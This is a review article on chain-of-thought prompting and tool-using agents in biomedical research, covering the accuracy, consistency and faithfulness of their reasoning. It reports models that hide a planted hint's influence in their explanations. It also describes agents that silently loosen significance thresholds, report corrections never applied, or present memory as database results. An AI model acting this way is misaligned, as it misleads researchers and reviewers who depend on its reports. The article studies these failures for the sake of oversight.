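# Chain-of-thought prompting and tool-using AI agents in biomedical research: how reliable they are and what oversight they need

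## How chain-of-thought prompting and tool-using agents work

Chain-of-thought prompting and tool-using agents are two ways of making a large language model work through a problem in stages instead of answering at once. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text (the prompt) and continues it piece by piece, with each piece depending on everything before it. On its own it can only write text, so it cannot run a statistical test or look up a gene. Biomedical questions often require both, because the data fill tables with thousands of rows and curators keep changing the databases that hold the background knowledge. Since 2022, researchers have asked models to write out their reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting) and have then connected them to programs they can run and databases they can search (tool-using agents).

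### Written reasoning

Direct prompting asks a model for the answer alone, while chain-of-thought prompting asks it to write out intermediate steps first. For example, a model might be asked how likely it is that a healthy child carries the faulty gene behind cystic fibrosis when each parent has one faulty copy. The disease appears only in people with two faulty copies. With direct prompting, the tempting answer is one half. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model can write that the child could have inherited four equally likely combinations, and that one of them causes the disease, so three remain for a healthy child. Two of those three include a faulty copy, so the answer is two thirds. Once the text rules out the combination that causes the disease, the right fraction is a much more natural continuation.

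In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before the question (eight for most of their arithmetic tests), and the model imitated the examples' format. A later variant needs no examples. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) applied this variant to medical exam questions. They first prompted the model with "Let's think step by step" to produce the reasoning, then asked it which of the options A to D followed from that reasoning. Their direct prompt skipped the first step.

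How much chain-of-thought prompting helps depends on the model and the question, and why it helps is only partly clear. Wei and colleagues tested two variants, one that replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, so the model could do extra computation without writing any steps, and one that asked for the reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as direct prompting, so writing out the steps before answering seems to account for some of the improvement. It remained unclear what computation inside the model produces the answer, and the written reasoning may not describe that computation even when it reads like an explanation.

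A single chain can go wrong at any step. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many chains for the same question and keeping the most common final answer. This works because models pick each next piece of text with some randomness, so repeated runs take different routes. From $m$ chains with final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, self-consistency returns

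$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

which is simply the answer with the most votes. If five chains on the carrier question end in two thirds, one half, two thirds, two thirds and one quarter, the method returns two thirds.

If each chain independently has a 60% chance of being right, at least three of five are right about 68% of the time, and the figure climbs towards 100% as the number of chains grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that voting can succeed even when only 30% of chains are right, provided the wrong ones are spread over many different answers. But if most chains share one mistake, perhaps because the model's training text repeats an outdated claim about a gene, sampling more chains makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. Voting also needs a fixed set of possible answers, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so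 it suits choosing among five genes far better than writing a report on a dataset.

Reasoning models write such steps without being asked, because their training rewards it. The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) presented in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), describes how it was trained. The first version, R1-Zero, attempted problems, and a program checked the final answer or ran the code. The program also checked that the reasoning was in the required format. Training made successful attempts more likely, without any human-written reasoning to copy. The full R1 added curated examples, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. R1-Zero's reward depended on outcome and format,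 so it did not directly reward true intermediate steps. It is hard to say how far this applies to other reasoning models, because the implementation details of OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 are unknown (*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, 2025).

### The agent loop

Writing out its reasoning cannot give a model facts it never learned or the results of 20,000 statistical tests. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several rounds, choosing an action in each round and seeing the result before choosing the next.

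A person sets the goal. The model writes a plan and expresses its first action as a tool call, which is a structured request to run a program, a calculator or a database query. In many systems, the software around the model, called the harness, runs the request for it, as Ahn (2026) explains in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* The harness adds the result to the text that the model reads next. It also keeps the logs and sets the permissions. After reading the result, the model revises its plan and makes another call, or writes its final answer.

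The early template for this loop was *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which gave a model three actions on Wikipedia: search for a page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. Between actions the model wrote "thoughts", which change nothing in the outside world but stay in the text and influence the next action. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) still used a ReAct-style loop to test models released up to mid-2026.

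Yao and colleagues read through a sample of failed ReAct runs and found that 23% of the failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model struggled to recover. Other runs got stuck repeating the same thought and action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later examined sequential tasks such as the text game AlfWorld. It traced ReAct's gains to a close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the test task, and found no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions as such. So although ReAct is good evidence that a model can run this loop, it is weaker evidence of why the loop helps.

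Biomedical systems often add code execution, database queries and self-critique to the basic model. With code execution, the model writes a program, usually in Python or R, and the harness runs it, so the program does the arithmetic. Database queries pass through a wrapper, the code that connects an agent to a database or program and determines which fields and options are available to it. In self-critique, a model reviews its own answer and may revise it. Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, reviewed 43 studies and found tool use and self-correction at the core of every type of system. One of their examples, ESCARGOT, rewrites its own Python when the code fails. Another, GeneAgent, checks its claims about gene sets against 18 biological databases, which gives it outside evidence that a model does not get by rereading its own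 draft.

Researchers define "agent" differently. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research*, exclude GeneGPT, a model that queries genomic databases, because it has no persistent memory and no closed loop. Ahn prefers a spectrum, from chatbots through tool-using models to systems that steer laboratory experiments. A result for a model with one calculator may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent that runs a whole analysis will perform.

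### One task through the loop

Suppose a researcher has colon biopsies from six people with ulcerative colitis and six without. Sequencing has produced a table of activity counts for about 20,000 genes in each of the twelve samples, and a separate sheet labels each sample "case" or "control". The researcher asks an agent which genes differ in activity between the groups and which biological pathways those genes belong to, and an error can occur at each step of the analysis.

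1. Goal. "Differ" leaves open by how much, and whether to allow for age or for the hospital that took the biopsy. If the researcher does not specify, the model guesses, and may not mention the guess.
2. Plan. The model proposes to load the files, drop genes with almost no activity, test the rest and look up the hits. It may pick a test that does not suit count data.
3. Tool call. The model writes the code. If the table and the label sheet list the samples in different orders, and the code matches them by position, the program will run, print a tidy list of genes, and have compared two meaningless groups. There is a subtler trap in R, which by default takes the alphabetically first label as the baseline. Here that is "case", so a gene that colitis raises can appear as one that it lowers.
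4. Execution. The harness may lack a package or run out of memory. The error message sends the model back to rewrite the code, and a rewrite that gets past the error (by shrinking the data, say) can change the analysis.
5. Returned result. Harnesses often cut long outputs. The model may see the first fifty genes and treat them as the full list.
6. Revised plan. At the usual 5% threshold, 20,000 tests yield about 1,000 hits by chance alone, so the analysis needs a correction for multiple testing. If few genes survive the correction, the model may loosen the threshold until the list looks interesting.
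7. Database query. The wrapper may send outdated gene symbols, search mouse pathways instead of human ones, or return only the first page of matches. An empty reply can mean that no pathway matched or that the request failed.
8. Self-critique. Rereading the draft may expose a contradiction between text and table. It will not expose the mismatched labels from step 3, which leave no trace in the draft.
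9. Report. The text may describe a correction that the code never applied, or present the model's own memory of a pathway as the database's reply.

A crash at step 4 is visible, but most of the other errors are silent failures, which produce no warning and leave output that looks complete and correct. They also affect later steps. If labels are mismatched at step 3, the agent relies on them at step 9 when it writes several confident paragraphs about the biology of colitis.

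### Biomni, a general biomedical agent

Most biological agents handle one kind of task, but Biomni, from a Stanford-led team, is designed for biomedical research in general. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described it in a preprint, *Biomni*, and *Science* published a version in July 2026. By then, more than 10,000 laboratories were using a prototype, according to Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026).

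To choose its tools, the team had a language model read the 100 most recent papers in each of the 25 subject categories of bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, and list the tasks, software and databases that each study relied on. (The preprint's abstract mentions tens of thousands of publications, but this procedure gives 2,500, the figure that epocrates' *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026) reports for the *Science* version.) The team then kept fields relevant to drug discovery and clinical biomedicine, narrowed the list to about 1,900 recurring tasks, and removed by hand whatever was redundant or easy to do in a few lines of code. Scientists built the remaining tools with the help of coding agents, and each tool had to pass a test case. The result was 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

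Huang and colleagues concede that this procedure, which reads only recent papers, risks missing older techniques that still matter. Covering many fields also does not show that an agent has depth in any one of them, as the review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* notes about Biomni in that field.

The agent accesses databases in two ways. For those with a web interface, such as the variant database ClinVar, the team wrote one wrapper per database. The main model sends the wrapper a question in plain English, and a language model inside the wrapper reads the database's structure and writes the formal query. The main model then has much less detail to process, but the extra step is another point at which an error can produce the wrong query. The team downloaded the other databases and stored them as local tables, which go out of date unless someone refreshes them.

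When a request arrives, a separate language model picks the tools and data that look relevant, since the full catalogue would overload the prompt. The main model writes a numbered plan and carries it out in code. Using code is the main difference from ReAct-style chaining, where each action is typically one call to one tool. A block of code can loop over a hundred files, branch on a condition, and mix database calls with statistics. The harness returns the output to the model, which adjusts the plan, typically over 6 to 24 steps. For self-critique, *A Research Agent for All Biology* describes a second copy of the model that judges each intermediate output and can have the step repeated.

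Writing code also lets the agent improvise. Huang and colleagues report that in one long run on data from the developing human skeleton, the agent dealt with execution problems by subsampling the data and debugging. Debugging on a small sample is good practice, but if the agent also uses that sample for the final run, the result changes. A reader would have to check the code to find out whether it did.

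A scientist using Biomni can read its plan, watch each step and intervene at any time, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026). This is weaker oversight than a checkpoint, where the agent stops until a person or an independent program has checked its work. According to epocrates, Biomni's makers stress that it can produce plausible but wrong output and that a scientist has to verify its output. Much of the published evidence on Biomni comes from its makers, who have a commercial interest because they founded a company, Phylo, around the system.

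### Four meanings of reliability

People who call an agent reliable may mean that its result is correct, that it gives the same result when the task is repeated, that it truthfully reports what it did, or that it warns the user when it is unsure. An agent can have one of these properties without the others.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored its consistency as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeeded. Three successes in five give a score of 0.04, while five failures give a perfect 1. The mismatched labels in the colitis example would also score 1, because they would produce the same wrong genes every time. Consistency was low across all 15 models, even though the team set the sampling randomness to zero wherever a model allowed it.

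A correct answer can also come with faulty reasoning or invented facts. Yao and colleagues read samples of correct answers to general-knowledge questions and found invented reasoning or facts in 14% of those from chain-of-thought prompting and 6% of those from ReAct. In the exam study by Liévin and colleagues, a medical expert found a faulty reasoning step in two of the 16 chains that had reached the correct option. Scoring only the final answers would have missed all of these errors, which matters more than the exact percentages because the samples are small and the models old. Agents are easier to check because the harness logs which code ran, and a reader can compare the agent's report with the log.

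Warnings are useful only if they separate good results from bad ones. An agent that states 70% confidence on every task and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which 30% to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. The models' ability to tell successes from failures had improved on a customer-service benchmark but not on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks such as web research.

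Their own scheme divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness means that performance holds up when a tool fails or someone rewords the request, and safety concerns how severe the failures are. They treat accuracy separately, and none of their twelve metrics measures whether an agent's account of its work is true. Over 24 months of model releases, they found that reliability improved only slightly while capability rose rapidly. Neither benchmark is biomedical, so showing the same gap in gene-expression analysis, for example, would require separate tests.

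### Kinds of evidence

Njei and colleagues found that most evaluations of these systems took place in simulations or laboratories, with few clinical pilots or real deployments. Even a high score should be checked, because the answers used for scoring may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service benchmark because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

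| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled comparison | Run the same tasks with and without one component; removing a part from a complete system is an ablation | Whether that component makes the difference | Whether the effect holds for other models and tasks |
| Benchmark | Score many outputs against a reference standard, such as a published analysis or an expert's answer | How often the results match | Whether the standard is right and the method sound |
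| Audit | Read the code and logs, or plant faults on purpose | Silent failures that a score misses | How common they are in everyday use |
| Case study | Follow an agent through one real research question | What an agent can achieve, and with how much help | How many similar attempts failed |
| Study of people | Give reviewers AI output that contains known errors | Whether they catch the errors or show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against other evidence | Whether they behave the same way in their own daily work |

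## Experiments that compare answers with and without written reasoning

Controlled comparisons of chain-of-thought with direct prompting give mixed results on biomedical questions. Chain-of-thought prompting usually lowers accuracy slightly when the answer is already in a clinical text, and it helps some larger models with questions that take several steps of inference. Many recent models reason by default, and for them an instruction to reason step by step seems to make little difference or to lower accuracy slightly.

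### Clinical text

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these comparisons, with 95 models and 87 tasks. The tasks use health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. They include diagnosing a disease from a note, extracting events, answering questions and summarising. The direct prompt forbade any explanation but required the same answer format as the chain-of-thought prompt.

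With chain-of-thought prompting, 82 of the 95 models scored lower. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, fell from 44.2 to 40.7 on a 100-point scale that averages all the tasks, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 44.8 to 43.3. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than one point. The team also tried four other pairs of prompts on four of the models, and scores fell every time, so the wording of the original prompts does not explain the drop.

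The loss averaged 5.8% of the direct score in the strongest fifth of models and 9.9% in the weakest fifth. Wu and colleagues infer that reliable reasoning requires more competence than weaker models have. However, the weakest models had much lower direct scores, so the same loss in points is a larger percentage for them. Averaging the paper's per-model results gives a loss of about 2.4 points for the strongest fifth and under 2 points for the weakest. Individual models also varied a lot. BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, lost nearly half its score, while one version of the even smaller Qwen3-0.6B gained 9%.

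Longer reasoning was associated with larger losses in accuracy. For four models, the team grouped answers by the number of words of reasoning and compared each group with direct answers to the same questions. GPT-4o's loss grew from roughly 5% in the group with the shortest reasoning to 15% in the group with the longest. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, but the accuracy of direct answers fell much less across the same groups, so difficulty cannot explain the whole pattern. However, the team didn't set the length of the reasoning, so the comparison doesn't establish that a word limit would restore the lost accuracy.

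Losses were smaller when the reasoning repeated more of the medical concepts in the source text. Numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations (such as "plt" for platelet count) were more common in reasoning that ended in a wrong answer.

To classify the errors, Wu and colleagues had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning of four models on three hard tasks, one predicting death and two diagnosing disease from hospital records. It looked for three types of error:

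- Hallucination, a claim that the record does not support or that is medically false, appeared in 7.7% of GPT-4o's reasoning and in 23% to 28% of the other three models' reasoning.
- Omission of an important fact from the record was rare (3% or less) in three of the models, but appeared in 87.8% of the reasoning from Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model.
- Incompleteness, where the reasoning breaks off or does not justify the answer, followed the same pattern. The rate was 96.8% for Me-LLaMA-70B and at most 0.5% for the others.

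A clinical expert reviewed a sample of 200 and confirmed at least 97% of the errors that o3 had flagged, but this check did not measure how many errors o3 missed. The expert also noticed that the models sometimes treated a patient's past conditions as current. Direct prompting produces no written reasoning to inspect, so these error rates do not prove that the errors in the reasoning caused the lower scores. Some of the loss may come from formatting. One analysis included only models that gave a usable answer more than 90% of the time with chain-of-thought prompting, which suggests that others often failed to do so.

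Nagar, Schlegel and colleagues (2024) found a similar loss in classification in an earlier study, *LLMs are not Zero-Shot Reasoners for Biomedical Information Extraction*. They tested three open models that are now old, and chain-of-thought prompting lowered each model's score by four to five points. The largest, Llama-2-70B, fell from 40.3 to 35.9, and to 28.0 with voting over several chains. They also had the models pick out named entities, such as body parts, by assigning a broad label and then a narrower one. This raised Llama-2-70B's score for locating the entities from 8.6 to 10.3, but the two smaller models' scores fell. The gain has little practical value, because specialised programs score about 90 on established tests of this kind. Nagar and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps little because such tasks depend on specialised vocabulary and on what the labels mean.

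### Exam questions and model size

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, tested how size affects accuracy within one family of models. They used Google's Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and MedGemma, a version with extra medical training. The table gives the percentage of 7,663 multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly, with a margin of error of ±1.2 percentage points.

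| Model | Direct | One chain | Vote over five chains | At least 1,024 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 34.6 | 27.7 | 27.3 | 46.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 44.1 | 40.2 | 41.7 | 49.1 |
| MedGemma, 4 billion | 47.2 | 46.6 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 55.3 | 58.4 | 61.2 | 66.8 |
| MedGemma, 27 billion | 59.9 | 61.7 | 76.9 | 80.1 |

With a single chain of reasoning, the smallest model scored 6.9 points lower than when it answered directly, and the largest Gemma model scored 3.1 points higher. The last column gives results for a method in which a program kept sending the model its own reasoning with a request to continue, until the text reached 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With this method, even the smallest model beat its direct score by 11.6 points, which suggests that small models can benefit from written reasoning. The program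 also prompts the model to reflect on what it has already written, so the method combines longer reasoning with self-critique.

The benefit of long reasoning disappeared when the prompt included a text that contained the answer. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, MedGemma 27B scored 74.7% with direct prompting when given the abstract. A single chain of thought raised this to 77.4%, but 1,024 tokens of reasoning lowered it to 70.1%. All five models ended 7 to 13 points below their best setting. This fits the losses Wu and colleagues found on clinical text, which also often contains the answer.

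Large models did not always gain from written reasoning either. When MedGemma 27B answered the PubMedQA questions without the abstracts, writing a single chain of thought lowered its score from 43.3% to 35.3%. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), Xu, Gao and colleagues tested nine open models with up to 14 billion parameters on four sets of medical questions, with and without written reasoning. The median change with reasoning was a loss of 0.4 points, but three models lost more than ten points.

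GPT-4o did slightly better with chain-of-thought prompting on a Portuguese exam for medical graduates. Abrantes (2025), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Medical Question Answering in Portuguese*, asked it each of 148 questions five times. It scored 86.5% with the bare question, 88.5% with a brief instruction and 89.2% with chain-of-thought prompting. The last score is higher than the first by only four questions and the second by one, so neither gain is statistically significant. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, scored 78.4% both with the bare question and with chain-of-thought prompting. The bare prompt did not forbid an explanation, so the models may have written some reasoning without being asked.

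### Clinical inference and decisions

If chain-of-thought prompting helps with inference, its benefit should be clearest on questions that require a model to combine several facts. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) wrote 40 such questions for *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*. Each has a premise and a statement, and the model must decide whether the premise entails the statement, contradicts it or does neither. In one question, a woman with severe kidney disease takes metformin, a diabetes drug, at a dose that is dangerous for her, and the statement predicts that the treatment will protect her kidneys. To judge the statement, the model has to combine the drug, the dose and her kidney function.

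Jullien and colleagues found that mean accuracy across six models rose from 0.196 with direct prompting to 0.226 with chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4o-mini gained most (0.105 to 0.183), while o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed. Both averages are below the one in three expected from random guessing. When asked about the underlying facts, such as whether a particular dose of metformin is safe, the models were right about 92% of the time. The researchers conclude that models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it.

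The low scores may partly reflect errors in the answer key. The statement that a drug works counts as a contradiction in the key when the premise reports that patients improved but includes no comparison group. The paper's discussion of one such item gives "neutral" as the correct answer, which makes more sense because the drug may or may not have worked. With only 40 items and a key that may be wrong for some of them, a difference of 0.03 is weak evidence that chain-of-thought prompting helps.

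Scores on clinical decisions changed much more, in both directions. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tested several decisions in each of 36 cases from a medical manual. They used MedPrompt, which combines chain-of-thought reasoning with worked examples and repeated runs with the answer options reordered. When the examples resembled the case, GPT-4o's score for choosing diagnostic tests rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, but its score for listing possible diagnoses fell from 71.1% to 56.0%.

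Few of the study's comparisons were statistically significant, and the design cannot separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the examples or the shuffling. The main score also counted how many of the right options a model chose without subtracting for wrong ones, so a model could improve its score by ordering more tests.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the task. When an answer depends on several steps, as in the question about carriers of cystic fibrosis, the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step. If the answer is already in a clinical note, each extra sentence can introduce a wrong number or an outdated diagnosis, and that error then affects everything the model writes afterwards.

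Model strength matters because errors accumulate. If each step is right with probability $q$, and one wrong step spoils the answer, a chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $q^n$. With ten steps, a model that gets 99% of steps right succeeds about 90% of the time, while one that gets 95% right succeeds about 60% of the time. Real models sometimes correct earlier mistakes, so the formula exaggerates the damage, but it shows why a small difference in accuracy per step can determine whether written reasoning helps.

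Training also makes a difference. Wu and colleagues tested eight sizes of Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, with built-in reasoning switched on and off. With it off, Qwen3-8B scored 33.9 with direct prompting and 33.3 with chain-of-thought prompting. With it on, the scores were 40.0 and 37.1. Built-in reasoning raised the direct-prompting score at all eight sizes, by roughly 2 to 6 points. So written reasoning can help with clinical text, but telling a model to think step by step seems to be a poor way to obtain it. A likely reason is that training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, whereas the instruction mostly changes the format of the output.

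Instructing a model to reason step by step probably matters little for the models of 2026, many of which do so by default. The evidence is indirect, since the 2026 comparisons by Xu and colleagues and by Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula used open models from 2025 or earlier. The results for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from 40 items. For users of current models, choosing how much built-in reasoning to allow is more useful. The Gemma results suggest allowing more when the model has to rely on its own knowledge and less when the prompt already contains the answer.

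### Whether written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer

Written reasoning might be useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy, provided it showed readers how the model reached its answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it accurately describes what determined the answer. Most tests of faithfulness alter the prompt or the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

A common test plants a hint. The researcher records the model's answer to a question, then asks again after adding a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." If the answer moves to B, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it. The usual measure is

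$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{answers that moved to the hint and mention it}}{\text{answers that moved to the hint}}.$$

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. When a hint named a wrong option, they chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. In most of these explanations, a doctor would have seen medical reasons for the wrong option and no sign that the prompt had suggested it.

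Models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint, and the rate also depends on which text the researcher reads. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open reasoning models on general questions and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the built-in reasoning, compared with 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. Afolabi and colleagues seldom found a mention of the hint, perhaps partly because they examined the explanations that models gave with their answers.

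*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might draw a model's attention to option B, and the medical reasons it then writes down might still contribute to the choice. That reasoning is incomplete but not false. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on it. A search for the word "hint" would misjudge both cases.

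In another test, Afolabi and colleagues blanked out one reasoning step at a time and reran the model. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that this test cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information found elsewhere in the text.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong, and they take this as a sign that the reasoning was often unfaithful. But ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct, so a few changes could produce a high rate. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points when steps were missing.

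Xu and colleagues damaged the reasoning more heavily by cutting it short, deleting or reordering steps, or replacing a key word, and then had the model continue from the altered text. For 11 of 14 models, average accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points. The question remained in the prompt, so a model could have worked out the answer again. The result therefore shows that the models could do without that particular text, but it doesn't show that the reasoning never contributes.

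The team also altered the questions, for example by changing "acute" to "chronic" in one that asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, still wrote about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across 11 open models, the answer stayed the same and the reasoning did not mention the edit in 72.9% of such cases.

That figure probably overstates the problem, because two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them. Leaving out a patient's new age may also be reasonable if age does not affect the choice. The mountain sickness example is more worrying, because the reasoning repeated a detail that was no longer in the question.

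Two other studies from 2025 suggest that models often choose an answer without using the reasoning they write down. Afolabi and colleagues describe work by Bedi and colleagues, who replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". Accuracy dropped substantially in every model, which suggests that the models had relied partly on familiar associations between questions and answers. When Jullien and colleagues read the reasoning on their clinical items, much of it seemed to justify an answer the model had already chosen, for example by repeating a percentage from the premise.

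Training can make written reasoning less informative. Young describes work by Chen and colleagues in which reinforcement learning led models to use hints more often, but their reasoning mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

### How imperfect reasoning can still help a reviewer

In *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) argue that visible reasoning helps clinicians work out why their judgement differs from a model's. This can be useful even when the reasoning is not faithful. Suppose a model recommends stopping a drug and writes that the patient's platelet count is 40. A reviewer can look up the count, and if it is actually 140, the recommendation needs another look. The expert who worked with Wu and colleagues found errors this way, by noticing that the reasoning treated past conditions as current, a mistake that a diagnosis alone would not have revealed.

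Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative" because it did not seem to drive the final choice. They say it may still help a reader check the answer, but they did not test whether it does. Sim and Chen likewise offer an argument but no experiment that measures how many errors reviewers catch with and without the reasoning. Explanations can also persuade doctors to accept a wrong answer, so any benefit has to be weighed against that risk.

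A reviewer can check only what the model writes. If a hint or misleading phrase in the prompt produced the answer and the written reasoning doesn't mention it, the conclusion can be wrong even when every sentence of the reasoning is medically accurate. Reasoning without visible errors is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is right, though a false statement in it is a good reason to investigate the answer.

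## Experiments that switch calculators, code and databases on and off

Giving a model tools usually raises its scores on biomedical questions, sometimes by more than 50 percentage points, though some experiments show no gain and a few models score lower. The gain is largest when a tool supplies something the model lacks, such as an exact formula or a database record. Many of the larger gains also have other causes, because the system with tools often had help from a stronger model, several attempts at each question, or questions written to fit the tools.

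### Clinical calculators

Doctors often estimate things like kidney function or stroke risk by entering a patient's values into a calculator that has already been checked. In a study published in 2025, Goodell, Chu and colleagues tested whether language models would also do better with calculators. Websites such as MDCalc are for human users, so the team wrote OpenMedCalc, a set of calculators that a model can call, as they explain in *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?* They tested it on 48 calculations.

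With these calculators, wrong answers fell from 88% to 16% for agents based on Meta's LLaMA and from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents, according to Ahn. The calculators also beat retrieval, which looks up relevant text for the model, and running code in a general interpreter. The models are now old, and the size of the gain depends on how often a model is wrong without the calculators. Unaided ChatGPT was wrong in only about a third of the team's trials, according to *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026).

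The calculators probably worked best because they handle two of the three things a model has to get right. *MedCalc-Bench*, a 2024 benchmark, lists these as knowing the formula, finding the patient's values in the notes, and doing the arithmetic. Retrieval can supply the formula and a code interpreter can do the arithmetic, but a validated calculator does both, so the model only has to choose the calculator and fill in the values.

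Ocampo Osorio and colleagues tested these parts separately on a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench, which has 1,100 patient notes and 55 calculators. Their hand-written code covered 22 of the calculators and 440 of the notes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024.

| Source of the formula | Source of the values | Who did the arithmetic | 440 covered cases | All 1,100 cases |
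|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's memory | Model read the note | Code the model wrote | 57.6 | 44.7 |
| Supplied as text | Supplied | Model, in text | 91.5 | 83.5 |
| Supplied as text | Supplied | Code the model wrote | 98.6 | 90.5 |
| Hand-written calculator | Model read the note | The calculator | 97.5 | 39.0 |

On the covered cases, the model scored 40 points higher with the hand-written calculators than with code written from memory, though it read the values from the same notes in both conditions. It got 97.5% right when it knew which values to look for, so it evidently read them well, and most of the gap must come from the formulas. When the researchers supplied formulas and values, running code instead of calculating in text added 7.1 points on the full set. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, it added 3.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

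The hand-written calculators don't cover the other 660 cases, which limits their overall score to 40%. None of the 22 calculators computes a points-based score, where the values tend to be harder to find. When the researchers supplied formulas and values, the larger model reached 91.1% by using a calculator where one existed and model-written code elsewhere.

### One kidney score by three routes

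Creatinine clearance estimates how well the kidneys filter blood, and doctors use it to set drug doses. For men, the Cockcroft-Gault formula is

$$\text{clearance (mL/min)} = \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight}}{72 \times \text{creatinine}},$$

and for women the result is multiplied by 0.85. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) work through a case in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*. An 87-year-old man is 163 cm tall and weighs 48 kg, and his blood creatinine is 1.4 mg/dL. The question specifies which weight to use: the actual weight if it is below the "ideal" weight for his height, and otherwise an adjusted weight between the two. His ideal weight is 59.6 kg, so the actual weight applies and the answer is $53 \times 48 / (72 \times 1.4) = 25.2$.

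If the model does the arithmetic in text, it has to recall the formula, choose the right weight and multiply correctly. Using the ideal weight by mistake gives 31.3, and a multiplication error could give almost any number.

If the model writes code, Python will multiply correctly, but the formula still comes from the model's memory. If the program uses the ideal weight, it will print 31.3 every time without a warning.

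A validated calculator already contains the formula and the rule about weight, so it returns 25.2 if the inputs are right. But if the notes also mention a creatinine of 1.1 from an earlier admission and the model uses that value instead, the calculator returns 32.1. The other two routes would give the same wrong result.

| Error | Arithmetic in text | Code written by the model | Validated calculator |
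|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in the arithmetic | Possible | Removed | Removed |
| Wrong formula or weight rule | Possible | Possible | Removed, if the calculator is right |
| Wrong value from the notes | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Wrong formula chosen for the question | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Program that does not run | Does not arise | Possible | Unlikely after testing |

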